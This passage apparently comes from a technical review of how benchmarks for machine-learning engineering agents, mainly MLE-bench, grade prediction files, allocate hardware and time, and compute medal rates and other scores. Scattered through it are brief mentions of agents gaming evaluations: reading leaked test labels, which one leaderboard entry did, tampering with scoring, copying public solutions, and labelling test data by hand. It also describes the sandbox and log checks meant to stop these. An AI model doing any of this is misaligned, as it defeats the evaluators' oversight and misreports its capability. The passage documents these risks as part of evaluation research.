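Some competitions instead number the pixels down each column. Under that convention, the same text marks a square near the bottom left, and the two squares do not overlap. A common measure for masks is the Dice coefficient, which is twice the overlapping area divided by the sum of the two masks' areas. Here it would be 1 if the agent used the right convention and 0 if it used the wrong one. A format check would not catch the mistake, because the text is well formed either way.

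### When the grader changes the metric

A grader can also match every row correctly but calculate something different from what entrants were told to optimise. In one MLE-bench competition, entrants had to recognise toxic comments without penalising comments just for mentioning a group such as women or Muslims. The metric combines several areas under the ROC curve, some covering only comments about one group. These areas depend on how the model ranks comments from least to most toxic.

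However, the grader converts every prediction of 0.5 or more to 1 and every lower prediction to 0 before it calculates the areas. Suppose a model gives two toxic comments 0.4 and 0.3, and two harmless ones 0.2 and 0.1. Both toxic comments rank above both harmless ones, so the area should be 1.0. But the grader converts all four predictions to 0, so they tie and the area is 0.5.

Kaggle scored the human entrants on their unrounded predictions, so this conversion probably puts agents at a serious disadvantage on this task. An agent has no reason to expect the conversion, because the area under the ROC curve normally does not depend on which side of 0.5 the predictions fall. The benchmark's list of known problems omits it. The agent's file is valid and its score is plausible, so someone has to read the grading code to find the fault.

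The molecule competition has a smaller discrepancy. According to its description, the grader treats any average error below one billionth as one billionth, which limits the best possible score to about −20.7. MLE-bench's grader omits this limit, so a perfect result on even one type of interaction would give a score of minus infinity. A file containing leaked answers could get this score, though predictions made without access to the answers are very unlikely to be accurate enough.

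### The validation server

A local server checks an agent's file during the run. Chan and colleagues explain that it runs the competition's own grader on the file, so this check follows the same rules as the final one. The agent receives either a confirmation or an error message.

The server withholds the score because an agent can check an unlimited number of files. If it returned scores, an agent could send thousands of slightly different files and work out the answers from the scores. The error messages described above concern columns, identifiers and the range of the predictions, so they do not help an agent guess the labels.

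A confirmation means only that the grader could calculate a score. The file with the mixed-up identifiers would pass, and so would a mask with the wrong pixel order or a file with 0.5 for every item. The server helps catch careless formatting if the agent uses it. Chan and colleagues found that agents did not always use it, although the agents' instructions encouraged them to, and that many of the agents' files were invalid.

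The team also changed the scaffolds to make valid files more likely. They gave MLAB an action for validating a submission. They made AIDE treat any solution that does not produce a submission.csv as faulty, and consider this when choosing which solution to submit. An agent's ability to produce a valid file therefore depends partly on its scaffold.

The sample submission is another guide to the right format, but it is wrong in one competition, where the task is to judge from chest X-rays whether tubes and catheters are in the right place. The script that prepares the data left out of the sample some columns that the written description includes. If the grader requires those columns, the validation server will reject a file that copies the sample, and the agent can still correct it. An agent that copies the sample and skips this check would lose the attempt.

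### Comparison with benchmarks that grade behaviour

Grading only a file leaves the agent free to use any method, and the same file always gets the same score. Grading requires no human judges or language models and takes little time compared with a run of up to 24 hours. Some graders use shortcuts to keep grading fast. For the abdominal scans, the grader assigns the worst possible distance instead of calculating it if the predicted shape is more than ten times as large as the correct one.

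Errors can go unnoticed at more points in benchmarks that grade an agent's behaviour than in those that grade a prediction file. In *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, Liu (2026) audited two public leaderboards using their published records, without running any agents. One was the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which includes a test where agents change flight reservations for a simulated customer. The test's grader runs only when the conversation formally ends. HAL's general-purpose agent often sent a closing message and stopped, which did not count as an ending, so the grader ran on only 51% of its conversations, compared with 98% for an agent written for this test. HAL recorded the ungraded conversations as failures.

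When Liu graded the missing conversations, the general-purpose agent's accuracy rose from 30% to 43%, and a 13-point gap between the two agents disappeared. Much of this gain came from tasks that an agent passes by leaving the database unchanged, so passing them does not show that the agent did useful work. On tasks that required a change to the database, accuracy rose only from 28% to 33%. The agent had made the required change in all 23 of the ungraded conversations that passed on these tasks, so HAL had recorded solved tasks as failures.

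MLE-bench is less exposed to this error because the grader looks for a file however the agent ends its run. It counts a missing or invalid file as a failure but records these cases separately in its reports, and Chan and colleagues publish the share of attempts that produced a file and the share that produced a valid one. Liu recommends that every leaderboard include a similar measure, the share of attempts that reached the grader. Missing runs can still affect the results. Five entries on the MLE-bench leaderboard include incomplete runs, which count as failures and are disclosed in a footnote.

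A benchmark may also grade what an agent reports instead of what it did. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) gives the example of MedAgentBench, where agents work with simulated medical records. When an agent tries to add to a record, it is told the request succeeded, but the record does not change. The grader scores the request itself. The maintainers chose and documented this design, but agents are not told about it. A prediction file avoids this problem because it is the finished product, and the grader compares it directly with the answers.

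Prediction files should also be easier to regrade after someone corrects a grader, because this only requires running the corrected function on the same table. Regrading a benchmark with conversations can require replaying every action in a reconstructed environment. In τ²-bench, the other benchmark in Liu's audit, the regrading program did not detect how four sets of conversations had been recorded, and it rebuilt the environment without some of the necessary tools. The scores fell by 59 to 82 points, and no error stopped the process.

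Recalculating a score requires the saved predictions. Developers who submit results to the MLE-bench leaderboard provide grading reports, which contain scores but no predictions. If the MLE-bench team corrected the grader for toxic comments, it could not calculate new scores from these reports alone. Results are also comparable only if they come from the same version of the grading code. In March 2026, the maintainers of the UK AI Security Institute's version pinned its sandbox to the same version of MLE-bench as the rest of their software.

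### What the file does not show

The file contains no evidence of how the agent made its predictions. An agent could break the rules by looking at the unlabelled cactus photographs and writing down the answers itself. If its answers were accurate, the file could be identical to one from a trained classifier. Enforcing the ban on manual labelling therefore requires reading the agent's logs.

A low score is also hard to interpret, because it can have several causes, such as a weak model, scrambled identifiers or a faulty grader. Reviewers need the agent's code and logs to tell which cause applies. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) examines a similar problem in five benchmarks where agents operate websites and software. It classifies 150 recorded failures as agent failures, grader mistakes, broken tasks or cases with insufficient evidence. Because the audit covers only recorded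 failures, it cannot estimate how often graders wrongly record a success. That matters for prediction files because an agent that finds the answers in its data folder will get an excellent score.

The grader does not assess the code. A clear, well-tested program gets the same score as disorganized scripts that nobody could run again, if both produce the same predictions. The grader also does not check whether the saved code can reproduce the file or whether the model is fast enough to use. These properties can matter more than a small gain in accuracy to a company that wants to put a model into service.

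The prediction file also contains no record of the computing time or language-model output used to produce it, and two equally good files can differ greatly in both. Chan and colleagues ask developers to report the model, scaffold, hardware, running time and internet access behind each result, along with any Kaggle solutions they put in the agent's instructions. These details come from the developers' own records, which can be wrong. Liu found that HAL's software counted some calls to language models twice. Among 134 runs with usable logs, 70 had exactly double the correct token count, while 46 were correct. The leaderboard listed one run at $149.98 when its actual cost was $74.99. The error affected some agents and not others, so it also distorted comparisons of their value for money.

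## The sandbox: processors, time and network access

A benchmark's sandbox sets the processors, memory, disk space, time and network access that an agent has to produce its prediction file. MLE-bench has a recommended sandbox, but developers do not have to use it, and many entries on its leaderboard were produced on other machines.

### The standard machine

For each attempt, Chan and colleagues gave the agent 36 virtual processors, 440 GB of memory, about 4 TB of disk space, one Nvidia A10 graphics processor (GPU) and 24 hours. A virtual processor is a share of a physical one, usually half a core. A GPU does thousands of simple calculations at once, which suits the large matrix multiplications in neural networks. The A10 has 24 GB of its own memory, which has to hold the neural network, the current training examples and the intermediate results during training.

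Kaggle gives its users free access to an older GPU with 16 GB of memory, though many competitors also use their own hardware. Competitors often have weeks or months for a competition, while the agent has a day.

The A10 trains only the predictive model. The language model that drives the agent usually runs on its provider's servers, so the sandbox's hardware limits don't apply to a large part of the computing behind a result. A developer can switch to a bigger language model without changing anything in the sandbox. The main restriction on the language model is that the agent's 24 hours include the time spent waiting for its replies.

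### What the container isolates

The agent works inside a Docker container, which packages a program with the files and software it needs and keeps it separate from the rest of the machine. Programs inside can read the container's own files and any folders the developer connects to it. The MLE-bench container holds the dataset, the validation server and Python packages for machine learning. If every attempt starts from a fresh copy of the container, no agent finds files left from an earlier attempt, and an agent that deletes something important harms only its own attempt.

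The agent can open any file that developers put in the container's data folder, including one that contains or reveals the test answers. The validation server runs a grader that compares the agent's identifiers with the answer table, so developers have to let the server read that table while preventing the agent from reading it, for example with file permissions.

Agents could also tamper with the scoring. Kampa and colleagues calculate the final score for their benchmark, 1GC-7RC, outside the agent's workspace, using their own copies of the scoring script and data.

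Network access is harder to settle because agents may need it to install a package or download a pretrained model, which is a neural network already trained on a large general collection of images or text. Adapting such a model to a new task takes far fewer examples and much less computing than training one from scratch. But network access also lets agents reach Kaggle and GitHub, where many winning solutions are public. MLE-bench forbids agents from viewing these solutions, so if the connection is open, someone has to read the logs to check whether they did.

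One compromise is to filter the agent's network connection. *ScienceFlow* (2026), from Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab, describes an agent that could access only software packages and public pretrained models. This blocks the easiest way to copy a solution, although someone may have trained one of those public models on the competition's own data.

Kampa and colleagues forbid agents to use the internet or install packages, and require them to train from scratch on six of the seven tasks. For the seventh, outlining objects in photographs, they supply two pretrained models because an agent could not train a competitive one within the 80-minute limit. They check logs and files after each run and disqualify any violations. Banning pretrained models makes it easier to see what the agent built itself, but it also makes the test less like ordinary practice, since engineers usually start from a pretrained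 model.

### No GPU, one GPU or two

Chan and colleagues tested how much the hardware matters by running GPT-4o in the AIDE scaffold on three machines that differed only in their GPUs. The medal rate (± standard error) was 9.1% ± 1.0 percentage points with no GPU, 8.7% ± 0.5 with one and 10.2% ± 2.0 with two. The one-GPU result comes from 36 seeds and the other two from three seeds each.

These results are too imprecise to show that GPUs made no difference. The gap between no GPU and one GPU is 0.4 points, with a standard error of about 1.1. A rough 95% interval for the effect of adding one GPU runs from a gain of nearly two points to a loss of more than two and a half. For an agent with a medal rate of about 9%, a two-point gain would be substantial. The experiment could not have reliably detected a gain of up to five points from the second GPU.

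GPT-4o was also unlikely to benefit much from better hardware. About two thirds of its medals came from the 22 low-complexity tasks, some of which need little computing. About 45% of its attempts on the standard machine ended without a valid prediction file, and faster hardware does not fix formatting errors. Chan and colleagues read several logs from the two-GPU runs and found no attempt to use the second GPU. The experiment therefore showed only that one 2024 model could do little with a GPU.

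Newer agents appear to gain more from extra GPUs. Huawei's agent had up to two GPUs per task and won medals in 70.2% of its attempts. *ScienceFlow* estimates that a limit of one GPU would reduce this to 63.6%. The estimate removes the medals from tasks that used two GPUs, without rerunning those tasks. The agent might still have won some of those medals with one GPU, so the true loss is probably smaller than 6.7 points.

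The records for individual tasks make some loss plausible. Six tasks used two GPUs, and the agent won a medal on each of them in at least one of three runs. On the steganography task and a product-photo classification task, the first medal came after more than 22 hours on average, so an agent with half the computing power would have had little time to spare.

Huawei's agent left its GPUs idle much of the time, using an average of 27.5% of their capacity on the 54 tasks with complete records. A GPU may sit idle while the agent writes code, loads data or waits for the language model.

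Some agents from late 2026 rarely use a GPU, even when they are given one. *Science Prediction Universe* (2026), which tests agents on scientific prediction, gave each agent an Nvidia H20. Agents checked for a GPU in 98% of runs but completed a calculation on it in only 22%. This second share ranged from 7% of runs with Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro to 52% with OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. Agents had to install the GPU software themselves, and 36% of the runs that started a GPU job hit an error, most often because a software library failed to load. The MLE-bench container comes with common packages installed, so its agents should have fewer of these problems.

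Runs that used the GPU lasted a median of 4.9 hours, compared with 1.0 hours for the rest. *Science Prediction Universe* suggests that the GPU helped agents test their chosen approach faster but did not make that approach a better match for what the benchmark measured. If so, extra hardware helps most when the approach is already a good match.

### What an agent can do without a GPU

An agent without a GPU can still do well on tables of numbers and categories, where a common method is gradient-boosted trees. A decision tree makes a prediction from the answers to a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a taxi trip was longer than five kilometres. Boosting builds many small trees in sequence and fits each one to the errors of the earlier trees. Training consists largely of sorting and counting values, which ordinary processors do quickly.

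Small text and image tasks are also feasible. For the competition on insulting comments, an agent can count the words in each comment and fit a simple model to the counts. The cactus dataset is 25 MB, so an agent can train a small neural network on it using ordinary processors.

Huawei's agent ran eight of the 75 MLE-bench tasks without a GPU and won medals on four. The first medal took about five minutes on average on one of the four, predicting the properties of materials for transparent electronics, and about ten hours on another, the H&M recommendation task. The eight tasks mostly involve tables or event logs, so they give little indication of how the agent would do on all 75 without a GPU.

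Running without a GPU affects larger image, sound and language tasks most. If training a model once takes ten minutes on a GPU and five hours on ordinary processors, an agent could train it 144 times in 24 hours with the GPU and four times without. Without the GPU, the agent could still submit something, but it would have almost no chance to compare alternatives or recover from a mistake. Twelve of the 22 Lite tasks use images or sound as raw data, and a benchmark designed for ordinary processors would have to drop or shrink many such tasks.

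### Shorter runs and smaller datasets

1GC-7RC also provides a GPU, but its runs are shorter. Its seven tasks have limits of 40 to 120 minutes on one Nvidia A100, and a monitoring program stops any agent that exceeds its limit by more than 30 seconds. One pass through all seven takes at most seven hours, so the five repetitions that Kampa and colleagues use take at most 35 GPU hours per agent. The short limits favour methods that learn quickly over architectures that would overtake them only after, say, ten hours of training.

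Reinforcement learning creates a stronger need for small tasks, because a language model makes many attempts at each task and training adjusts it to favour the attempts that scored well. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, calculate that running an agent's code once on standard tasks takes almost 200 seconds on average. If the agent made eight attempts of 20 steps each and ran its code once per step, a single training example would take almost nine hours of running code if nothing ran in parallel.

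Zhou and colleagues reject the obvious remedy of keeping only a small part of each real dataset because it breaks the comparison with people. The human scores come from models trained on the full data and graded on the full test set, so they don't apply if either is cut down.

Instead, they use language models to invent small tasks with the same structure as real ones. One agent takes the outline of an existing task, such as the type of data and the number of categories, and applies it to a new subject. A task on classifying animals might become one on judging road damage. The agent also sets a hidden rule that determines the answers. For instance, damage might depend on the share of edge pixels in an image, with some blur added as noise. A second agent writes a program that generates 50 to 200 examples and trains several simple models on them. Those models' scores serve as milestones for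 partial rewards.

On these tasks, the code runs in less than 15 seconds on average, so the nine hours in the example above fall to 40 minutes or less. Zhou and colleagues trained three versions of Alibaba's Qwen3 this way and tested them on MLE-bench Lite. Their medal rates were 20% to 67% higher, in relative terms, than those of the same models trained only to imitate example solutions. Skills learned on tiny invented datasets therefore carry over to real competitions to some extent.

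Tasks this small would make a poor benchmark on their own. With so few test examples, which of two good agents scored higher would often come down to luck. The answers also follow a rule that a language model made up, and real data are rarely so orderly. And an agent whose code always finishes in seconds gets no practice deciding whether an eight-hour training job is worth starting.

### Giving the agent more time

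Chan and colleagues also gave GPT-4o 100 hours per task instead of 24. They raised AIDE's limit on the number of solutions it could try from 500 to 5,000, then saved and graded its preferred solution every hour. The agent won many of its medals in the first couple of hours and added more slowly after that. By the end, its medal rate was 11.8%, about a third higher than the 8.7% for the standard runs.

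The number of medals sometimes fell from one hour to the next. AIDE has no access to the test scores, so it chooses its preferred solution mainly by validation score. Suppose a bronze medal requires a test accuracy of 0.900. After ten hours, AIDE's preferred solution has a validation accuracy of 0.910 and a test accuracy of 0.904, which would win the medal. An hour later, AIDE switches to a solution with a validation accuracy of 0.915 but a test accuracy of 0.897, and loses the medal.

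Newer agents also win medals late in the run. By the fourth hour, Huawei's agent had produced a medal-winning solution to 35 of the 75 tasks in at least one of its three runs, and by the end the count was 54. On the easier Lite tasks, *ScienceFlow* gives a medal rate of 77.3% after 12 hours and 80.3% after 24, so the second half of the day mattered much less. Once any solution to a task reaches medal level, these counts include the task even if the agent later switches to a worse solution. They therefore make agents look better than they would under the hourly grading that Chan and colleagues used.

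On the public leaderboard, an agent called PiEvolve has two entries with the same language models and hardware, one with 12 hours per task and one with 24. Its medal rate was 52.0% in the shorter runs and 61.3% in the longer ones. Both entries include incomplete runs, so the gap may not be entirely due to time. Another agent, MLEvolve, also reached 61.3% with only 12 hours per task.

AIRS-Bench, the benchmark built from research papers, gives each agent 24 hours on an Nvidia H200. This processor has 141 GB of memory, nearly six times as much as the A10, so agents can train or adapt considerably larger language models. The result also depends on how the agent spends its time. Foster and colleagues added a step in which a language model compares proposed solutions and picks the most promising one before the agent runs anything in full. With this step, the agent needed about 15 hours to match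 the score it reached in 24 hours without it.

### Giving the language model more tokens

An agent's budget also includes tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes. MLE-bench sets no limit on them, but many other benchmarks do. The UK AI Security Institute tested how such limits affect scores in *More compute, more capability* (July 2026). Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens per task improved performance by about 25% on two software-engineering benchmarks. In a set of cybersecurity tasks, about 8% were solved only with a budget of at least 10 million tokens.

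The gain from a larger token budget depends on how large the budget already is. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) measured the gains from budgets larger than published evaluations usually allow. On SWE-Bench Pro, a software-engineering benchmark where the usual limit is already about 16 million tokens, raising it to 30 million added only 0.3 percentage points. On FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, going from 1 million to 10 million added about 12 points on average, with large differences between models.

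Newer models generally made better use of a large budget. AISI estimates that with 2.5 million tokens, one recent model has an 80% chance of completing a cybersecurity task that would take a skilled person about 40 minutes. With 50 million tokens, that task length rises to about four hours. GPT-4o's modest gain from 100 hours on MLE-bench is therefore a poor guide to what a current model would do with the same extra time.

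None of the benchmarks in these experiments grades prediction files, so the size of the effect may differ on those that do. AISI found that more tokens seem to help most when an agent can check its own work, and may help less when feedback is delayed or noisy. On prediction-file tasks, an agent can check its work by calculating a validation score, but it may have to wait hours for a model to finish training, and the score is only an estimate. On MLE-bench, o1-preview used about 1.9 million tokens per attempt, near the lower end of the range where AISI saw scores rise.

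### What an evaluation costs

One pass through MLE-bench takes up to 1,800 GPU hours, because each of the 75 tasks can run for 24 hours. Running the recommended three seeds raises the maximum to 5,400 hours. The 36 seeds that Chan and colleagues ran with GPT-4o took up to 64,800 hours, or more than seven years on a single GPU. Few university groups have the computing resources to run that many seeds, which helps explain why most results use three.

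Language-model use is an additional expense. In one pass, o1-preview with AIDE read 127.5 million tokens and wrote 15 million. The price varies greatly with the model. Huawei's agent used an inexpensive one, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and *ScienceFlow* reports an average language-model cost of less than $5 for every task. That figure excludes the cost of GPUs and, on tasks where the agent won a medal, all spending after the first medal.

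Storage can also be a constraint. The full set of competitions takes up 3.3 TB, and agents add trained models and intermediate files. Huawei's agent regularly saves its work so it can return to an earlier state. *ScienceFlow* estimates that if the agent kept a complete copy each time, a limit of 32 GiB per task would reduce its medal rate from 70.2% to 59.1%. Saving only what had changed cut disk use by 91% and kept every measured task under the limit.

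The Lite split needs only 528 GPU hours per pass and 158 GB of data. Developers can reduce the GPU hours further by running several tasks on one GPU. *DataMaster* (2026), which tests an agent that improves the training data while the model stays fixed, ran four Lite tasks at once on each H20. But an agent's speed then depends partly on what the other three are doing.

AIRS-Bench has only 20 tasks but usually runs ten seeds of each. Foster and colleagues needed 200 H200s for 24 hours, or 4,800 GPU hours, to evaluate their agent once. They developed their method on records of earlier runs to avoid running a full evaluation after every change.

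### Different machines on one leaderboard

*Operand Quant* (2025) describes an agent that kept to the recommended machine and time limit. Many other agents on the MLE-bench leaderboard did not, as this selection of entries shows.

| Agent | Main language model | Virtual processors | Memory | GPU | Hours | Medal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R&D-Agent | GPT-5 | 12 | 220 GB | one V100 | 12 | 35.1% |
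| *Operand Quant* | GPT-5 | 36 | 440 GB | one A10 | 24 | 39.6% |
| AIRA-dojo | o3 | 24 | 120 GB | one H200 | 24 | 31.6% |
| ML-Master 2.0 | DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 36 | 252 GB | two RTX 4090s | 24 | 56.4% |
| MLEvolve | Gemini 3 Pro | 21 | 234 GB | one H200 | 12 | 61.3% |
| MARS+ | Gemini 3 Pro | 48 | 220 GB | two H100s | 24 | 62.7% |

MARS+ had 48 GPU hours per task and R&D-Agent had 12. The difference in computing power was even larger, because MARS+ used Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, which is much faster than the 2017 V100 that R&D-Agent used. The leaderboard lists running time but not hardware, so readers can't tell from it how much computing power each agent had.

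Better hardware does not guarantee a higher rank. AIRA-dojo ran on an H200 for 24 hours and won fewer medals than R&D-Agent, which ran on a V100 for 12 hours. The entries also differ in their language models, scaffolds and dates, so readers cannot tell from the table how much of any gap is due to hardware. A small lead over an agent that ran on weaker hardware is still little evidence of a better method.

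Developers' descriptions can understate these differences. *Toward Ultra-Long-Horizon Agentic Science* (2026), which introduced ML-Master 2.0, calls its setup "almost the same" as the one MLE-bench requires. The number of processors matches, but the agent had two GPUs instead of one, each considerably faster than an A10. *Humanize MLE Agents* (2026) is more open, listing the hardware and time limits of the systems it uses for comparison and noting that they differ.

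*Praxist* (2026) takes the stricter approach of comparing agents only on the same pool of hardware, and it does not compare its results with the public leaderboard. This removes one source of unfairness, but each agent attempted the 75 tasks only once, so the comparison does not show how much the results would vary between runs.

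## How a raw metric becomes a headline score

When a run ends, the grader gives each task one score in that competition's metric. The benchmark then combines these scores into a single result for the agent. MLE-bench counts medals, while other benchmarks measure where each score falls between a poor result and a good one. The two approaches can rank the same agents differently.

### Why raw scores cannot be averaged

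A benchmark might have two tasks. The first uses the area under the ROC curve as its metric, where higher is better. The second is to predict taxi fares, and its metric is the error in dollars, where lower is better. Agent A scores 0.95 on the first task and has an error of $4.00 on the second. Agent B scores 0.60 and has an error of $3.50.

Someone might negate the error so that higher is better on both tasks. Agent A then averages −1.53 and agent B −1.45, so B wins. But if the error is measured in hundreds of dollars, A averages 0.46 and B 0.28, so A wins, even though the agents' predictions are the same.

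Raw scores on two tasks may not be comparable even when the tasks share a metric. Lupidi and colleagues point out that published results can span very different ranges on two tasks that both use accuracy. An accuracy of 90% might be a record on one task and below average on another. A benchmark therefore needs reference points for each task, and Kaggle's leaderboards provide a ready-made set.

### Medals and the medal rate

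MLE-bench applies Kaggle's own medal cut-offs.

| Teams | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 99 | top 40% | top 20% | top 10% |
| 100 to 249 | top 40% | top 20% | top 10 places |
| 250 to 999 | top 100 places | top 50 places | top 10 places, plus 0.2% of teams |
| 1,000 or more | top 10% | top 5% | top 10 places, plus 0.2% of teams |

In a competition with 1,500 teams, the top 150 earn at least bronze, the top 75 at least silver, and the top 13 gold. The gold cutoff is ten places plus 0.2% of the 1,500 teams, which adds three. MLE-bench looks up the scores at these ranks on its saved copy of the private leaderboard and gives the agent the best medal its score would have earned.

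The medal rate is the number of medals divided by the number of attempts, including attempts without a valid prediction file. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, made 225 attempts (three on each of the 75 tasks) and won 17 medals, for a medal rate of 7.6%.

Chan and colleagues say the cut-offs vary so that a medal always reflects a similar level of achievement, but these levels match only roughly. A bronze medal requires a place in the top 40% when 250 teams enter and in the top 10% when 999 do. The medal rate also counts gold and bronze equally and gives no credit for narrowly missing a medal.

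A rate of 100% would be extraordinary by human standards. Chan and colleagues found that, as of October 2024, only nine people had ever won medals in 75 different Kaggle competitions. Those people had years to do it and could choose which competitions to enter, while an agent has to attempt all 75.

### Counting several attempts as one

Because results vary between runs, Chan and colleagues also report a measure called pass@k. It estimates the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a task wins a medal. If an agent has made *n* attempts at the task and *c* of them won medals, the estimate is

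pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of *k* attempts that contain no medal. The benchmark's result is the average of these estimates over all the tasks.

Suppose an agent makes 16 attempts at a task and wins a medal on four of them. When *k* = 1, the estimated chance of winning at least one medal in *k* attempts is 1 − 12/16, or 0.25. When *k* = 8, there are 12,870 ways to choose eight attempts from the 16, and 495 of them include only failures, so the estimate is 1 − 495/12,870, or about 0.96.

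In the AIDE scaffold, o1-preview won at least one medal on 16.9% of tasks with one attempt at each and on 34.1% with eight. If every attempt had a 16.9% chance of a medal whatever the task, eight attempts would win at least one medal on about 77% of tasks. The actual share was much lower because o1-preview won repeatedly on certain tasks, while on most of the others eight attempts were no better than one. GPT-4o needed six attempts to reach 17.0%, about the same as o1-preview's rate with one.

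Pass@8 overstates what a user would get from running the agent eight times, because the user would still have to work out which of the eight prediction files would win the medal without seeing the test scores. A single-attempt rate doesn't depend on this choice, since each attempt produces only one file.

MLE-Dojo's results get a similar boost, because Qiang and colleagues report the better of each model's two runs per task. This favours models whose scores vary more between runs. A model that scores 40 and 80 gets 80, while one that scores 70 both times gets 70, even though the second model's average is ten points higher.

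### What the standard error covers

The error figure on the MLE-bench leaderboard is the standard error across repeated runs of the whole benchmark. Suppose an agent attempts all 75 tasks three times and wins 45, 45 and 48 medals. Its medal rates are 60%, 60% and 64%, with a mean of 61.3% and a standard deviation of 2.3 points. Dividing the standard deviation by the square root of three, the number of runs, gives a standard error of 1.3 points. The leaderboard entry for MLEvolve has this mean and standard error.

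Three runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. The usual rule of thumb, that a 95% interval extends two standard errors on either side of the mean, works only with many more runs. With three, the interval extends about 4.3 standard errors on either side, from about 56% to 67%.

The error figures in the MLE-bench paper appear to come from a different formula than the leaderboard's, one that treats all of an agent's attempts as independent trials with the same chance of success. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 225 attempts, this formula gives the paper's figure of 1.8 points, while the leaderboard lists 1.6 for the same agent. The difference is small, but it means the two sets of figures are not strictly comparable.

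A more serious limitation is that repeated runs use the same tasks. Disarray, an agent that combines language models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, won medals in 20 of the 22 Lite split competitions in each of its three runs, so its leaderboard entry is 90.91 ± 0.00. The zero means only that the runs had the same total, and the rate would probably have been different on another 22 competitions. A separate problem is that Disarray used leaked test labels, as its developers disclosed.

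A rough estimate of this uncertainty treats the 22 tasks as a random sample from a large pool of similar ones. If Disarray missed the same two tasks every time, the standard error is √(0.909 × 0.091 / 22), or about six percentage points. The 95% Wilson interval, which works better for small samples and rates near 100%, runs from about 72% to 97%. If the misses were instead spread over six tasks, one on each, the standard error is about three points.

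Even these error figures are only a guide, because Chan and colleagues did not pick the tasks at random. The figures matter for estimating how an agent would do on machine-learning competitions in general. When two agents are compared on the same 22 tasks, much of the uncertainty cancels out, because an easy set of tasks raises both scores. That comparison should use the difference between the agents on each task instead of a separate error figure for each agent.

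Foster and colleagues use the bootstrap to estimate the uncertainty in their AIRS-Bench results. A program repeatedly draws a new set of runs from the existing ones, allowing repeats, and recalculates the result each time. The spread of the recalculated results indicates the uncertainty. The program draws runs separately within each task, so the method accounts for some tasks having more variable results than others. Because it keeps the same 20 tasks throughout, the resulting interval does not show how much a different selection of tasks would change the result.

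### Scores that give partial credit

Several benchmarks replace the medal with a score that depends on how good the predictions are. *DSBench* uses what it calls the relative performance gap. With *p* for the agent's score on a task, *b* for a baseline's score and *g* for the highest score, the gap is the average over all tasks of

max((p − b) / (g − b), 0).

If the baseline is 50% accurate, the best solution 90% and the agent 80%, the agent scores 30/40, or 0.75. The formula also works for metrics where lower is better. With errors of 10 for the baseline, 4 for the best solution and 6 for the agent, the score is (6 − 10)/(4 − 10), or 0.67. Despite the name, a higher "gap" is better. An agent that does worse than the baseline scores zero.

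On a scale where 100 matches the highest score, GPT-4 in the AutoGen scaffold averaged 45.5 and human solutions averaged 65.0. The human average covers only the 22 competitions for which the researchers could collect code from Kaggle that still ran, while the agent's average covers all 74 tasks, including those on which it produced no file. The difference of about 20 points is therefore weak evidence of how far agents were behind people.

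MLE-Dojo uses a human rank score of

s = 1 − p/N,

where *p* is now the agent's place on the leaderboard and *N* is the number of entries. In a competition with 1,500 entries, rank 150 gives 0.90 and rank 750 gives 0.50. Qiang and colleagues calculate this separately for the public and private leaderboards and take the average. They chose it because they also use the score to train agents. An agent that climbs from rank 1,200 to rank 300 has improved a great deal, but counting medals would give it no reward.

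Lupidi and colleagues designed the AIRS-Bench score to give more weight to improvements near the best possible result. They first transform each raw score *s* with

φ(s) = −log₁₀ |s − s_opt|,

where *s_opt* is the best score anyone could get, such as 1.0 for accuracy. Going from 90% to 99% accuracy then counts as much as going from 99% to 99.9%, because both remove nine tenths of the remaining errors. The normalised score is

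(φ(s) − φ(s_min)) / (φ(s_sota) − φ(s_min)),

where *s_min* is the worst score from any agent's run on that task and *s_sota* is the best published result. A score of 0 therefore matches the worst run and 1 matches the published result. Failed runs also get 0.

For example, suppose the worst run is 50% accurate, the published best is 95% and an agent reaches 90%. The transformed scores are 0.301, 1.301 and 1.000, so the agent gets 0.70, whereas on a linear scale it would get 0.89. The logarithm gives a lower score because the agent makes twice as many errors as the published method.

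This score has two weaknesses. First, it depends on the worst run. If another agent later tries the same task and gets only 10% accuracy, the first agent's score rises from 0.70 to 0.76, although its predictions have not changed. Second, a perfect result has an infinite score, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, and any average that includes an infinite score is useless. *AIRA_2* reports an infinite average on a task about working out what a pronoun refers to, where the agent's best run got every answer right.

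Lupidi and colleagues also calculate Elo ratings from the agents' wins and losses against each other, with the published results as an extra player. The two methods give similar but not identical rankings. Elo ratings avoid the infinite scores but do not reflect the margin of victory.

A recent proposal puts a cap on the score. Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, recommend a clipped log-ratio for positive quantities such as running speed:

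s = G × min(3, max(0, log(J/J_base) / log(J_ref/J_base))).

Here *J* is the agent's result, *J_base* is a baseline and *J_ref* is a strong reference solution. *G* is 1 if the result passes a validity check and 0 if it fails. Suppose an expert's version of a program runs four times as fast as the baseline. An agent whose version runs eight times as fast as the baseline scores log 8 / log 4, or 1.5. The score reaches its cap of 3 at 64 times the baseline speed.

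Dong and colleagues derive the logarithm from two requirements. First, changing the unit of measurement should not change the score, so the score must depend only on the ratio of the result to the baseline. Second, if an agent doubles a program's speed and then triples it, the credit for the two steps should add up to the credit for a sixfold gain. The only continuous functions that satisfy both requirements are multiples of the logarithm. The cap is a convention, not part of the derivation, and it stops one task from dominating the average when the reference is barely better than the baseline.

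For Kaggle metrics, which often have no natural zero, Dong and colleagues recommend a linear score with the same floor and cap. On MLE-bench they set 0 at the median human submission and 1 at a gold medal. The table compares the methods on an invented competition with 1,500 teams. The best human entry is 95.0% accurate and the median entry is 93.0% accurate. A gold medal requires 94.5% and a bronze 94.0%. The baseline and the worst run both score 50%.

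| Agent's accuracy | Rank | Medal | *DSBench* | Human rank | AIRS-Bench | Dong and colleagues (linear) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96.0% | 1 | gold | 1.02 | 1.00 | 1.10 | 2.00 |
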